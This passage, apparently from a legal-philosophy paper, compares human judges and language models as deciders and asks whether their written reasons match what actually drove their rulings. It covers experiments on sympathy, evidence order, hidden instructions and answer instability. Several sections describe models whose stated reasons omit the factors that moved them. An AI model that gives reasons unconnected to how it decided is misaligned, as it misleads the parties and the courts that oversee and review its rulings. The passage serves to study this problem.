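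The evidence has two weaknesses, though. First, the judges split almost evenly on this case, but it was never close for GPT-5, so sympathy had much less chance to affect GPT-5's rulings. In the appeals with dissents that Suttle and Lillis used, where the law was closer, reversing the order of the parties changed many rulings. Second, only some models scored perfectly. Computertrends reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50%. The last two did no better than the judges, and their departures from the law need explaining as much as the judges' do.

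### What else can move a model

Lawyers have worried about sympathy more than any other improper factor in human judges, but there is no reason to expect it to be the main one for a language model.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects GPT models, using six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. An earlier study had given the same cases to about 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. They rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating passage came last. Bessis and colleagues gave the cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 in English translation, 720 times for each model and set of instructions. The order of the passages affected both models, GPT-5.2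 less than GPT-4o. Instructions that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation did not reliably remove the effect.

So GPT-4o, which seemed unaffected by bias in the general's appeal, is sensitive to order, and so are people. This partly answers the question Suttle and Lillis left open, of whether only machines have this sensitivity. But the experiment measured guilt on a scale from 1 to 10, which doesn't translate directly into a share of changed verdicts, so it gives no value of E for the formula.

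The instructions a court or supplier writes for a model may influence it more strongly. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The cases set a legal rule against a just outcome. Human participants balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. If such a model decided the eviction case, a single line in its instructions might determine who kept the flat, and the model would probably discuss notice periods or hardship in its judgment without mentioning that line.

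It is less clear that this counts against the models' faithfulness. Their reasoning changed together with their decisions, as it should if the reasoning describes what they acted on. An instruction to follow the law is also proper, and a court could publish it. The danger is in instructions that the parties never see. Models also differ a good deal in how they respond to instructions. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reprints the abstract of a study in which Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave models trolley-style moral dilemmas. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties rather than by consequences, whereas o3-mini followed it closely but did not balance the two approaches when told to.

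Katz and Zamir also report that requiring reasons affected the human participants' decisions but had little effect on the models'. Writing reasons first helped to produce the decisions of Liu's judges, but the models in these cases seem to have decided much the same with or without the writing. That doesn't make the models' reasons false, but it means they lack one role a judge's reasons can have, which is to help form the decision as well as report it.

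The models have a clear advantage on a different influence, the identity of the decider. Which judge hears a case can decide who wins it, but judges don't say in their reasons that another judge would have ruled the other way. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 123 retired judges and several models sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that on contract questions, results converged across model families, settings and prompt wordings, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. It is hard to see how the decider's identity could be a proper factor, and if it is improper, its silent influence is probably larger in human courts. Consistency doesn't rule out other silent influences, however, since the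 models could agree perfectly and still all be wrong if they treat a tenant's surname in the same way.

### Which gap is wider?

The first argument that the machine's gap is wider is that its decisions may have unfamiliar causes. Hill thought that machines would go wrong in ways that people do not anticipate, and *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* provides a mild example. The study gave sexual assault cases to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*. The models convicted less often than human jurors, in 21% of cases against 49%, and shared some of the humans' biases, including one against White defendants. But they also rated guilt as more probable when the complainant had reported the assault sooner, which hardly affected the human jurors. Lawyers often argue about late complaints, but they would misjudge how much the delay affects the models.

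Models may also lack stable knowledge of themselves, since models' own explanations in Mayne and colleagues' test were only slightly more useful than an unrelated model's. A model can write a fluent judgment for either side, as models did in Suttle and Lillis's experiment when acting as advocates. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from the quality of the prose about what produced the ruling.

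Human judges have versions of all these problems. Even law professors misjudged what would sway them, people often misreport their own choices, and a skilled judge can usually justify either result. Most importantly, none of the American judges disclosed the general's influence on them, so a model's disclosure rate cannot be lower than theirs.

That last point is weaker than it looks because it compares different tasks. The judges could not have admitted that they disliked Vuković without inviting an appeal. A model faces no similar risk in mentioning a professor's opinion that is already stated in an exam question. A better comparison would be with a model whose reasons an appeal court will read, in a case involving an improper factor that no judge could decently cite. That model might not disclose the factor either.

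Models and judges have both faced two cases that test the influence of sympathy. The models did better than the judges in one and equally well in the other. The order of evidence influenced both. There are no human figures to compare for instructions or for causes that nobody has looked for. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for some factors but untested for most, so any claim that it holds for language models in general is a guess.

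### The missing experiment

A much better experiment would give judges and models the same files with the same variations, and compare both their rulings and their reasons. No published study appears to have done all of this. *The Judge Variable* (2025) considers the simplest version, giving different judges an identical file, and reports that recruiting judges has proved impractical because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. It is difficult, but Spamann and colleagues managed it in seven countries.

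The participants would have to be real judges. Holste and Spamann argue that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to be informative about real courts, since most of the evidence shows that laypeople behave very differently from judges on legal tasks. The files should be new, because the general's appeal and the judges' answers to it are now public, and a model may have been trained on both. They should also include some cases that judges find close and some that the models find close, which a pilot study could identify. Otherwise, judges or models will seem unaffected by a factor merely because the cases were easy for them.

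Each file would vary at least one thing that ought to matter, such as a precedent, and several that ought not to. The irrelevant factors should include sympathy for a party, an earlier draft ruling left in the file, and the order of the briefs and the polish of their prose, which are both likely to affect a model's ruling. If the researchers varied only things known to bias people, the comparison would favour the machines.

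Sample size is a serious obstacle. If about four fifths of judges uphold a conviction, as they did in the seven-country study, researchers would need roughly 300 judges for each version of the general to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point gap. Varying several factors at once would at least let them use the same 600 judges to test each one. To test models, researchers would need many files and several models, because running one model 300 times on one file is more like asking one judge the same question 300 times than like asking 300 judges. They would also need enough repeated runs to separate a factor's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

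Judges and models would then write reasons under the same word limit and with the same warning that the losing party could appeal. Readers would sort the reasons by whether they gave the factor as a ground for the decision, mentioned it and dismissed it, or left it out. The researchers would have to define these categories in advance, because Young's disclosure rates depended heavily on the definition. The readers should not know which version of the file a text came from or whether a judge or a model wrote it. A model's style may reveal it, so readers should also record who they think wrote each text, to check whether they could tell. They would read only the final judgments, as the parties would. The researchers would count disclosures in the models' chains of thought separately.

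Each factor would then have its own E and D for judges and for models. If no factor had more silent influence on the models than on the judges, premise 3 would have good support for cases of that kind. More likely, judges would do worse on some factors and models on others. For example, sympathy might sway the judges, and a leftover draft might sway the models. Adding up the totals would not settle which was worse for the landlord, because he can prepare for a sympathetic judge but may never learn that the file contained a draft.

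## Whether good reasons must be the real reasons

If judges and models both leave out some of what influenced their decisions, the parity argument depends heavily on premise 2, the claim that incomplete reasons still do what we require of judicial reasons. The strong form of this premise is that we require only a sound legal justification, no matter who thought of it or when.

### Discovery and justification

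Philosophers of science distinguish how someone comes upon an idea from the evidence that supports it. A chemist may guess a compound's structure in a dream, and other chemists will accept the structure if their measurements agree with it. Richard Wasserstrom applied this distinction to courts in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Hutcheson's hunches belong to the discovery of a decision, and the published opinion sets out its justification. An argument is not open to objection just because the judge had a hunch first.

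Appeal courts mostly review whether a decision can be justified, whatever the judge's real reasons were. When a landlord appeals, for example, the court considers whether the statute requires sixty days' notice and whether the evidence showed fifty-five. It doesn't investigate what the trial judge felt about the tenant, and the landlord's lawyer normally can't question the judge about it. Under *English*, the court may find the justification in the case materials even if the judge never stated it. American appeal courts may also uphold a correct result for a reason the trial judge never considered.

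The comparison with chemistry is weaker in close cases. Measurements will usually rule out a wrong structure, however the chemist came to propose it, but a judge can often use the techniques that Liu and Li described to defend either result. Her published opinion then shows that the law allowed the result she chose, but not why she chose it over the other.

### A bribed judge and an honest one

Suppose a landlord bribes a judge to uphold an eviction that good lawyers could argue either way. The judge publishes a flawless opinion, with accurate facts, correct citations and an answer to every argument. In another town, an honest judge hears an identical case. She reads the papers, has a hunch that the landlord should win, and spends a week looking for weaknesses in that view. She finds none and publishes the same opinion, word for word.

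Hardly anyone would call the two judgments equally good, though they would be if only the justification mattered. A court that learned of the bribe would set the first judgment aside without considering whether the opinion was sound.

Part of what is wrong is that the judge sold a decision that was not hers to sell, and lied about it. A language model can't take money or betray an office, so that part of the objection doesn't apply to it. But the tenant also has complaints that don't depend on anyone's guilt. Her lawyer's arguments could not have changed the result, so her hearing was a pretence. The result depended on a payment that had no bearing on her legal rights, and a tenant with the same facts might have won before another judge. If a model upholds the eviction because of the tenant's surname and writes the same flawless opinion, she can still complain that an irrelevant fact decided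 her case and that someone with a different name would have kept the flat. Her arguments were also useless, unless one was strong enough to outweigh the surname.

Suppose instead that the bribed judge would have ruled for the landlord anyway. She would still be corrupt, and a court would still set her judgment aside, because nobody could safely trust her claim that the bribe made no difference. But her stated reasons would be faithful, and the tenant would have lost on the law. Corruption and unfaithfulness are therefore separate faults, and a model can give unfaithful reasons without being corrupt.

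The honest judge also reached her conclusion before she had reasons for it. Her conduct is acceptable because she would have dropped that conclusion if she had been unable to defend it.

That veto protects the parties less than it might seem to. If the case is so close that a hunch for either side would have survived the week's testing, the hunch decides it. The source of the hunch then matters a good deal, because the hunch may reflect twenty years of tenancy cases or a dislike of the tenant's accent. Wasserstrom's distinction explains why a judge may get her ideas from anywhere, but it doesn't follow that she may choose on any basis between two ideas that are equally easy to defend.

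When a model names the winner before writing its reasons, the reasons cannot change the ruling, because the ruling is already part of the text that the model is continuing. A court could have the model argue both sides before it rules, or have a second system reject weak opinions. Either safeguard might achieve little. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on what models decided, and a model that can write a fluent judgment for either side will rarely fail to defend its answer.

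### The reasons an official acted on

The universal inscrutability argument relies on a comparison between brains and networks, which Sarid and Ben-Zvi reject. They accept that nobody can trace the brain processes behind a decision, but think this is irrelevant. In their example, a lactose-intolerant woman refuses cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. A neurologist's account would describe groups of neurons and would not mention milk. When courts ask officials for reasons, they want the officials' motivating reasons, the kind the woman could give. People can usually supply such reasons, and others can then challenge them.

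Sarid and Ben-Zvi concede that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not. They deny that this makes people inscrutable, since we deal with such mistakes every day. They add that lawyers can criticize an official's reasons effectively because officials think much as lawyers do.

The experiments on judges count against part of this reply. Questioning may expose a judge who is hiding her sympathy for a tenant, but it won't help much with one who sincerely believes that she applied the law, because she will give the same answer again. The contrast with machines has also become less clear. Sarid and Ben-Zvi had in mind algorithms that produce only a prediction, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A language model produces reasons and can answer any number of follow-up questions about them, but being able to answer is no evidence that it acted on those reasons.

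Their best legal example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that his own department had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request", according to the passage reprinted in *Supreme Court agrees with Judge Furman that census citizenship question was added*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Steptoe.

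The Court found nothing wrong with the justification itself. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Secretary had weighed the risks and benefits and "articulated a satisfactory explanation for his decision", Courthouse News reports. The Court still sent the decision back to the department. "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise", Roberts wrote in an opinion quoted in The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019).

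Sarid and Ben-Zvi read the Court as considering only motivating reasons. This seems overstated, because the Court also assessed the quality of the justification. A more natural reading is that the decision needed a justification that was both good and genuine, and it failed because its justification, though good, was not genuine. On either reading, the case contradicts the strong form of premise 2, at least for government agencies.

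The Court objected because the only reason the Secretary gave appeared to be made up. It did not insist on complete candour, and it contrasted this case with the typical one, in which an agency has unstated reasons as well as stated ones. A judge who is moved partly by Horvat's remorse and partly by the legal argument she cites resembles the typical agency. The judge who cites a five-day shortfall that she would have called trivial for another tenant is more like the Secretary.

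A rule for agencies might not suit courts, for several reasons. A legislature often gives an agency a choice between policies, and a court that supplied a better reason for the agency's decision would be making that choice itself. A trial judge has less freedom, because she is supposed to reach the result the law requires, and an appeal court can work out that result for itself. Agencies also leave a trail of memos and emails, but American courts look behind an agency's official record only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", an exception from a 1971 case about a park. The dissenting justices in the census case feared that relying on this exception would encourage challenges based purely on pretext, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. If litigants could investigate judges in the same way, many appeals would become inquiries into the judge's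 motives.

These arguments are mostly about who should investigate and how disruptive that would be. They don't show that contrived reasons are harmless in court. Roberts worried that judicial review would become an "empty ritual", and an appeal seems just as empty if the opinion under review had nothing to do with the decision.

The American exception would also be of little use against a machine. It lets a court look behind the stated reasons only after a strong showing of bad faith, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that an algorithm never shows bad faith.

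### The institution's motives

Slosser and Olsen reply that if any motive matters in administrative law, it is the institution's. An official who has to elaborate on her reasons must therefore reconstruct what motivated the institution. They add that people tend to invent explanations for their own behaviour, and that this is one of the main reasons legal systems came to demand explanations that others can review.

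Many judgments lack a single mind whose motives could be reported. Several judges may sign one opinion for different reasons, and a clerk may have written it. But it is unclear what an institution's motive is. If it is whatever reasons the institution publishes, then no institution can give false reasons, and the bribed judge's opinion truly explains why her court ruled for the landlord. If the motive can differ from the published reasons, then the institution can misreport it, as the Commerce Department did. Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite the census case as evidence that a body can have motivating reasons of its own even when many people contribute to its decision.

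The second interpretation is more plausible, and it is a problem for a court that lets a model rule alone. The court's motives for installing the model, such as cost and speed, don't explain why a particular landlord lost. Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe an administrator who turns down a request for benefits. When the applicant asks why, the administrator explains only who appointed her, when and under what laws, and shows that she takes care to avoid bias. All this may be true and relevant, but the applicant still doesn't know why the request was refused.

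The court seems to have a motive for this particular ruling only if someone there considers the model's reasons and adopts them. Slosser and Olsen's reply is therefore more convincing when a judge checks a machine's draft and agrees with it than when the machine replaces her.

### Can correlations be a rationale?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to machine judges even if they are always accurate and anyone can inspect how they work. The argument starts with two imaginary creatures. A Martian physicist can predict every future event, including where the ink will fall on a judge's page, from the positions of particles and the forces between them. A "syntax monster" can predict every future text from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Each lives in a universe where its predictions are always right, and people there decide to replace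 their judges with it.

The Martian or the monster announces that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe particles and the monster can only describe patterns of characters. Neither answer is even a bad justification, because neither includes anything that could count for or against his having to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let the monster write an economist's forecasts or a newspaper's review of a novel, because nobody requires these to have a normative basis (one concerned with what ought to happen). But a judgment needs one, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes that AI systems can never provide it, however much they improve, because they also work from correlations.

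The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had argued, to the contrary, that a machine judge need not explain why it reached a result, provided it can give reasons that support the result. This is very close to the strong form of premise 2. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that an onlooker could write a defence of the Martian's ruling too, and Tom could still object that the ruling came from the arrangement of the planets. It makes no difference if the machine writes the defence itself.

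Another reply applies when the law allows more than one outcome. The court's choice is then right partly because the court reached it by a process that we could defend in advance as one that decides on reasons. This helps to explain what the bribed judge did wrong. Her opinion shows that the law allowed the landlord to win. But if the case was close, the law also allowed the tenant to win, and the tenant was entitled to a proper decision between the two outcomes, which the judge never made.

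The argument is weakest in its claim about how machines decide. Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a low standard for human judges, who meet it even if they apply rules mechanically, because a rule is at least the right kind of thing to cite. But as far as anyone could tell from its answers, GPT-5 followed the legal rules perfectly in the car accident case. If a clerk gave the same answers, we would say she was applying the rules.

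Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that AI systems only predict what people would regard as correct. That may describe what developers train the systems to do, but it leaves open how they do it, and a system could predict legal rulings by applying the law. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that a brain's activity gives rise to conscious reasoning that we can't reduce to that activity, whereas a machine's statistics give rise to nothing further. This difference is the point in dispute, so it needs more support than the thought experiment provides.

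Juries are another difficulty, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits. They give no reasons, deliberate in secret, and may agree on a verdict for different reasons. Two possible answers are that jurors decide only questions of fact, and that each juror has a normative basis for her vote even though nobody else learns it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi isn't certain that either is enough. But juries don't give defenders of premise 2 much help. A jury that gives no reasons doesn't mislead anyone about what its reasons were, so accepting juries is no precedent for accepting misleading reasons.

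### A conscientious judge who can't explain her decision

The human judges discussed so far who gave unfaithful reasons were biased, corrupt or mistaken about themselves. Cox (2026) argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that a judge with none of these faults will often give unfaithful reasons too.

Cox writes that critics of machine judges want an "aligned explanation". Someone who asks why a court decided as it did wants to know how the court reached the decision and why she should accept it, and she wants the two answers to match. If they don't, the published reasons are a poor guide to future decisions. Someone whose case matches hers on every point in the judgment may also get a different result because of something the judgment left out.

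The human judge's difficulty comes from *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain after all the facts are known. Cox illustrates it with an invented case, *Primo v. Turner*. Turner, a security researcher, sees an empty self-driving car heading for a crowded junction. She can hack into it and force it to pull over, but only to the right, where Primo is cycling. She does so, knowing that the car will hit him. The people at the junction are unharmed, and Primo sues her for his injuries. She asks Judge Hugh Mann to dismiss the claim, arguing that she acted out of public necessity.

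The judge thinks two theories of what he ought to do as a judge are each 50% likely to be correct. Under the first, public necessity doesn't excuse a defendant from paying someone whose body she used merely as a means of saving others. Under the second, public necessity is a complete defence. Under both, ruling for the wrong party or for the wrong reasons is an obvious and serious error. He has three possible rulings.

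| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Primo, because necessity doesn't excuse using him as a means | Right | Obviously wrong | 50% |
| For Turner, because necessity is a complete defence | Obviously wrong | Right | 50% |
| For Turner, on the same ground, with an admission that the judge found the case hard and tossed a coin | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong | 0% |

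The first two rulings are equally good from the judge's perspective, so it is rational to toss a coin between them. The coin lands in Turner's favor. If the judge mentions the coin in his opinion, he issues the third ruling, which is wrong on both theories, because under both the case has a clear answer that a coin can't supply. A judge who wants to be right will therefore leave the coin out. His opinion may be excellent law, but it doesn't report how he decided.

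Few cases are so evenly balanced, but Cox argues that the same thing happens in others. The judge might break the tie by considering which party could better afford the loss, and he couldn't say so in his opinion either. He might also weigh unequal probabilities by how serious each mistake would be. Suppose he thinks the first theory, which favors Primo, is 60% likely to be correct, but that wrongly ruling for Primo would be three times as serious as wrongly ruling for Turner. A ruling for Turner has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and a ruling for Primo has one of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. He should therefore rule for Turner even though he thinks Primo probably deserves to win, but he could hardly publish that reasoning.

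The argument has a gap at the point most relevant to premise 2. In the table, the second ruling is simply "right" if the second theory is correct, even though the opinion conceals how the judge chose it. Someone who thinks that judges owe the parties candour would say that the ruling is right about the law but wrong in its lack of candour. Cox deliberately takes no position on whether judges may conceal their reasons. The judge could also write that he found the question finely balanced, without mentioning the coin. Cox accepts that judges sometimes admit to uncertainty, but thinks that they suffer for it. Cox doesn't estimate how often judges are in this position.

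Sarid and Ben-Zvi note that an agency facing real uncertainty can sometimes rest its decision on a second-order reason, such as a policy of caution or the need to decide quickly. The agency can publish that reason because it is allowed to choose among the remaining options. Judge Mann can't do the same because, under both of his theories, he has no choice to make.

Cox concludes only that if even a good judge can't always give an explanation that matches the real reasons for a decision, a machine's inability to give one is no reason to prefer the judge. Cox doesn't conclude that the mismatch is harmless in either case, and suggests that anyone who is uneasy about it in machines should be uneasy about it in judges too.

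The argument also supports parity less than it first appears to. Judge Mann considered Primo's arguments, found that they left the case evenly balanced, and then used a method that gave both parties the same chance. A model that rules against a tenant because of her surname neither weighs the arguments nor treats the parties equally. Cox shows that people can act well and still give reasons that don't match how they decided. A critic of machine judges can accept this and still object to particular mismatches, including the bribed judge's.

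### Justification instead of transparency

Some ethicists argue that we should stop asking how algorithms reach their decisions and ask for good justifications instead. They imagine an opaque program that makes recommendations to a human decider, and a second program, trained on the relevant subjects, including moral philosophy, that writes an argument for each recommendation. The argument need not match how the first program reached the recommendation. They claim that this system would serve the goals for which people want transparency at least as well as a transparent one.

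The main example is a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably take away his appetite and cause mouth ulcers. He comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. His doctor overlooks this and favours chemotherapy, while the program recommends palliative care. If the program were transparent, he and his doctor would learn that it had relied partly on his ethnic group. That explanation would be true but unhelpful, and it might lead him to reject good advice. The second program would point out how chemotherapy would affect his enjoyment of food, and the doctor would see what she had missed.

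An accurate report of the reasons behind a decision can therefore be less useful than a good argument for it, especially when an algorithm relies on statistical proxies. But the patient can check this argument for himself, since he knows how much food matters to him. A landlord can also check a claim about the date on a notice. It is harder for him, or anyone else, to check whether a five-day shortfall ought to matter, and plausible arguments can be made for either side of such questions.

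The same ethicists discuss a bank whose program refuses a loan to a black applicant with a credit score of 680. The justification is that his score is below 720, which would be a reasonable standard if the bank applied it to everyone. But the bank refuses similar white applicants only if their score is about 660 or lower. The reason in each refusal letter is sensible on its own, but the practice is unfair, as the ethicists agree. They argue that the bank should compare its justifications across many decisions and needn't look inside the program. They may be right about the remedy, but their example shows that a series of sound justifications can hide discrimination from everyone who receives one.

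### Which purposes survive

Premise 2 is therefore too general. Unfaithful reasons can do some of what courts want from reasons and not the rest.

Stated reasons still let an appeal court check the law. If the eviction judgment gets the statute wrong, the landlord can point to the mistake and win, no matter what moved the judge or model. But the court can check only the grounds in the text, so it can't catch influences like the Chinese judges' uncited precedents.

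Lord Justice Henry also wanted the loser to know why he lost. The landlord learns from an unfaithful judgment why the law allowed him to lose, but not whether his lawyer's arguments made any difference or whether he would have won with sixty days' notice. If he would have lost anyway because of sympathy for the tenant, he may serve a perfect notice next time and lose again.

Having to give reasons can make an honest judge think harder about a hunch, even if her opinion never mentions it, because she is willing to change her decision. It can't do that for a judge who has taken a bribe, or for a model that writes its reasons after the outcome is fixed.

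Reasons that omit a bias can't help anyone detect it, and a persuasive opinion may stop people from looking. This matters more for a model than for one judge, since the same bias could affect every court that uses the model.

It is harder to say whether unfaithful reasons show people the respect that Sarid and Ben-Zvi think they are owed. A tenant who receives a careful legal argument is at least treated as someone who can follow one. But if her surname decided the case, she is following an argument that had no effect on the outcome. She might reasonably prefer a court that gave no reasons, because then she would know that she had not been told the real one.

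## Reasons as commitments that bind later cases

Premise 4 is the claim that human reasons have nothing else of value that a machine's reasons lack. But human reasons might have a valuable effect on later cases that a machine's reasons lack. When a judge gives a ground for a decision, lawyers expect her to apply it to the next case it covers, and they can rely on that expectation in court without knowing what led her to the first decision.

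### A reason is broader than its case

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer developed this idea in his article "Giving Reasons" (1995) and restated it in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. He observes that a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says she is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that she will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol implies that there is a reason to prescribe one to any such patient, though something else may outweigh it. Courts' reasons work the same way. After a boy suffocated under a sand pile, the California Supreme Court refused to let his father claim that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", a hazard that landowners must guard against because it tempts children. The court explained why sand piles in general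 do not count.

Schauer argues that this generality creates a commitment. If a court says that a fact justified its decision, and the same fact appears in a later case, the court must either decide the same way or explain why not. He compares this to promising, because other people reasonably rely on what the court said, and it is wrong to invite reliance and then undercut it. The commitment is presumptive, so other considerations can defeat it. Even so, a court that gives a broad reason constrains itself in cases whose facts it cannot foresee, which is why courts sometimes give narrow reasons or none.

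In the eviction case, the judge wrote that fifty-five days' notice does not satisfy a statute that requires sixty. Suppose a month later another landlord gives fifty-five days' notice to a tenant the judge dislikes, and the tenant's lawyer cites her earlier judgment. She can set this eviction aside too, point to a relevant difference, or admit that she was wrong before. She can't just call the shortfall trivial, as she would have done if this case had come first. The lawyer's argument works even though the judge decided the earlier case out of sympathy, just as people can hold someone to a promise he never meant to keep.

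She could have kept more freedom by writing that a short notice is invalid when the tenant has lost her job and has children at the local school. But that would have revealed her sympathy. To hide it, she had to give a reason that also protects tenants she doesn't like.

Schauer thinks that judicial opinions mostly set out the rules and precedents that support an outcome, whether or not they led the judge to it, and that people exaggerate the importance of judicial candour. This seems to help the parity argument, because if an insincere reason can bind a judge, a model's reason need not have produced its ruling to bind the model. The next tenant's lawyer could read out a model's paragraph as easily as a judge's, but whether that would achieve anything depends on how the model decides the next case.

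### How firmly human courts are bound

Human courts don't always follow their own reasons. Schauer's example is *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against private agreements that restricted the sale of homes by race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies only to acts of the state, so the Court said private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever a court enforces it. That reason would also cover a racist will, or a shopkeeper who asks the police to remove black customers as trespassers. The Court was unwilling to apply it that broadly, and it avoided mentioning *Shelley* in later cases about racially discriminatory trusts and trespass laws.

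A court can avoid an earlier reason without openly rejecting it by calling it dicta, or by distinguishing the earlier case, which means finding a difference that matters. Grant Lamond's *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) argues that distinguishing is hard to reconcile with the idea that precedents create rules. On this view, later courts must accept that the earlier court weighed the reasons correctly on the facts before it, but they needn't apply its words to different facts. The judge would have to accept that the first eviction was rightly set aside, but could still argue that a five-day shortfall matters less when the tenant is rich.

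Schauer replies that a court's words at least shift the burden of argument. A lawyer who can cite a favourable passage has an advantage over one who must explain it away. But that advantage can be small, since the precedent had no detectable effect on the American judges in the general's appeal.

### How a rationalization can become true

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, uses a related idea against Zerilli and colleagues, whose case for parity relied partly on evidence that people make up reasons for their choices after the fact. Peters accepts the evidence but argues that giving a reason also has a regulative function, because it leads people to adjust their later conduct to fit it. A recruiter who tells colleagues that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with less. If she adjusts to avoid that, experience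 will start to decide her cases even if it didn't decide the first one.

This could happen to the eviction judge without any help from a lawyer. After writing that the notice was too short, she may start counting the days carefully in every case, and by her tenth decision the reason may be true, though it was false of her first. Peters adds that rules experts first apply deliberately can become habits, so a judge's hunches may eventually come from rules she once had to look up. Peters acknowledges that prejudices can become habits in the same way. None of this would help the first landlord, because the judgment in his case would still give a false reason for his loss.

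Peters's best evidence comes from follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended a choice they had not made. When researchers showed participants the same pairs of faces again, those whose photographs had been switched kept choosing the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a political statement and were then falsely told which position they had supported. Many accepted this and defended the wrong position. Their views were still different a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

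These findings show that people stick to choices they have defended, but not that they apply their stated reasons to new cases, which is what the next tenant needs. Someone who praised a woman's earrings might choose the same photograph again without preferring earrings on anybody else.

Peters also argues that if people often failed to follow their stated reasons, we would hear more complaints about inconsistency. That may be right among colleagues who see each other's decisions every day. It is less convincing for courts, because a litigant rarely knows how his judge decided similar cases. Someone who read only one judgment in the general's appeal could not have complained that the judge was inconsistent about remorse.

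The machines Peters had in mind consist of two programs, one that decides and another that explains. Suppose the first predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, and the second attributes the prediction to age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The second program can't change the first, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. Peters thinks that letting the second program change the first would usually defeat the purpose, because the first program's accuracy comes from its freedom to use complicated patterns. This objection is weaker in law. A court that made its system decide evictions by the notice rule might lose some predictive accuracy, but the system is supposed to apply that rule.

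A language model also differs from Peters's machines because the same network produces both the ruling and the reasons. The reasons can affect what the model writes next if they stay in the text it is continuing, but carrying them into the next case is difficult.

### What a model carries from one case to the next

A language model's network changes only when its developer trains it further, so a model that has just written a judgment about notice periods starts the next eviction case with no record of that judgment unless someone supplies one. It also has no incentive to consider later cases when choosing its words. Schauer's courts are wary of giving broad reasons because they will have to follow them in later cases, but a model that starts afresh each time can rule that every short notice is invalid and then excuse one the next day.

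If the model reliably gave the same answers, its lack of memory might not matter much. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They took 500 U.S. federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then put each case as a question to three models 20 times, using identical wording and the least random setting. They called a model unstable on a question if it didn't name the same winner all 20 times.

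| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

OpenAI's o1, which has no low-randomness setting, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. The causes are uncertain, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that computers in a data centre may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which could change a word.

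The percentages make the models look more erratic than they were, because a single stray answer in 20 runs made a question count as unstable. GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable on many questions only because of a few such answers. But a question that a model would answer differently once in a hundred runs had about an 82% chance of being counted as stable. The models date from 2024, and the newer ones that Suttle and Lillis tested seem steadier but still imperfect.

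A lawyer compared pairs of contradictory answers from the models and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which is lawful only if it is no more extensive than necessary. Some runs produced the answer that the restriction met this standard, and others produced the opposite answer. Both answers gave respectable reasons. On Schauer's account, such reasons commit a court in later cases, so a court that published both would have committed itself to opposite results.

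The law tolerates very little instability from a judge. When a Virginia judge, James Shull, settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin, the state's Supreme Court removed him from the bench. A model is less random than a coin toss, since on most questions it produces one answer far more often than the other. But if the same file could have produced the opposite ruling, the stated reason did not constrain the model.

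Instability also reduces the weight a later court should give the ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes legal systems that officially treat an earlier decision only as evidence of what the law requires. The strength of that evidence depends on the circumstances in which the court made the decision, so a ruling that might have gone the other way on a second run is poor evidence of what the law requires.

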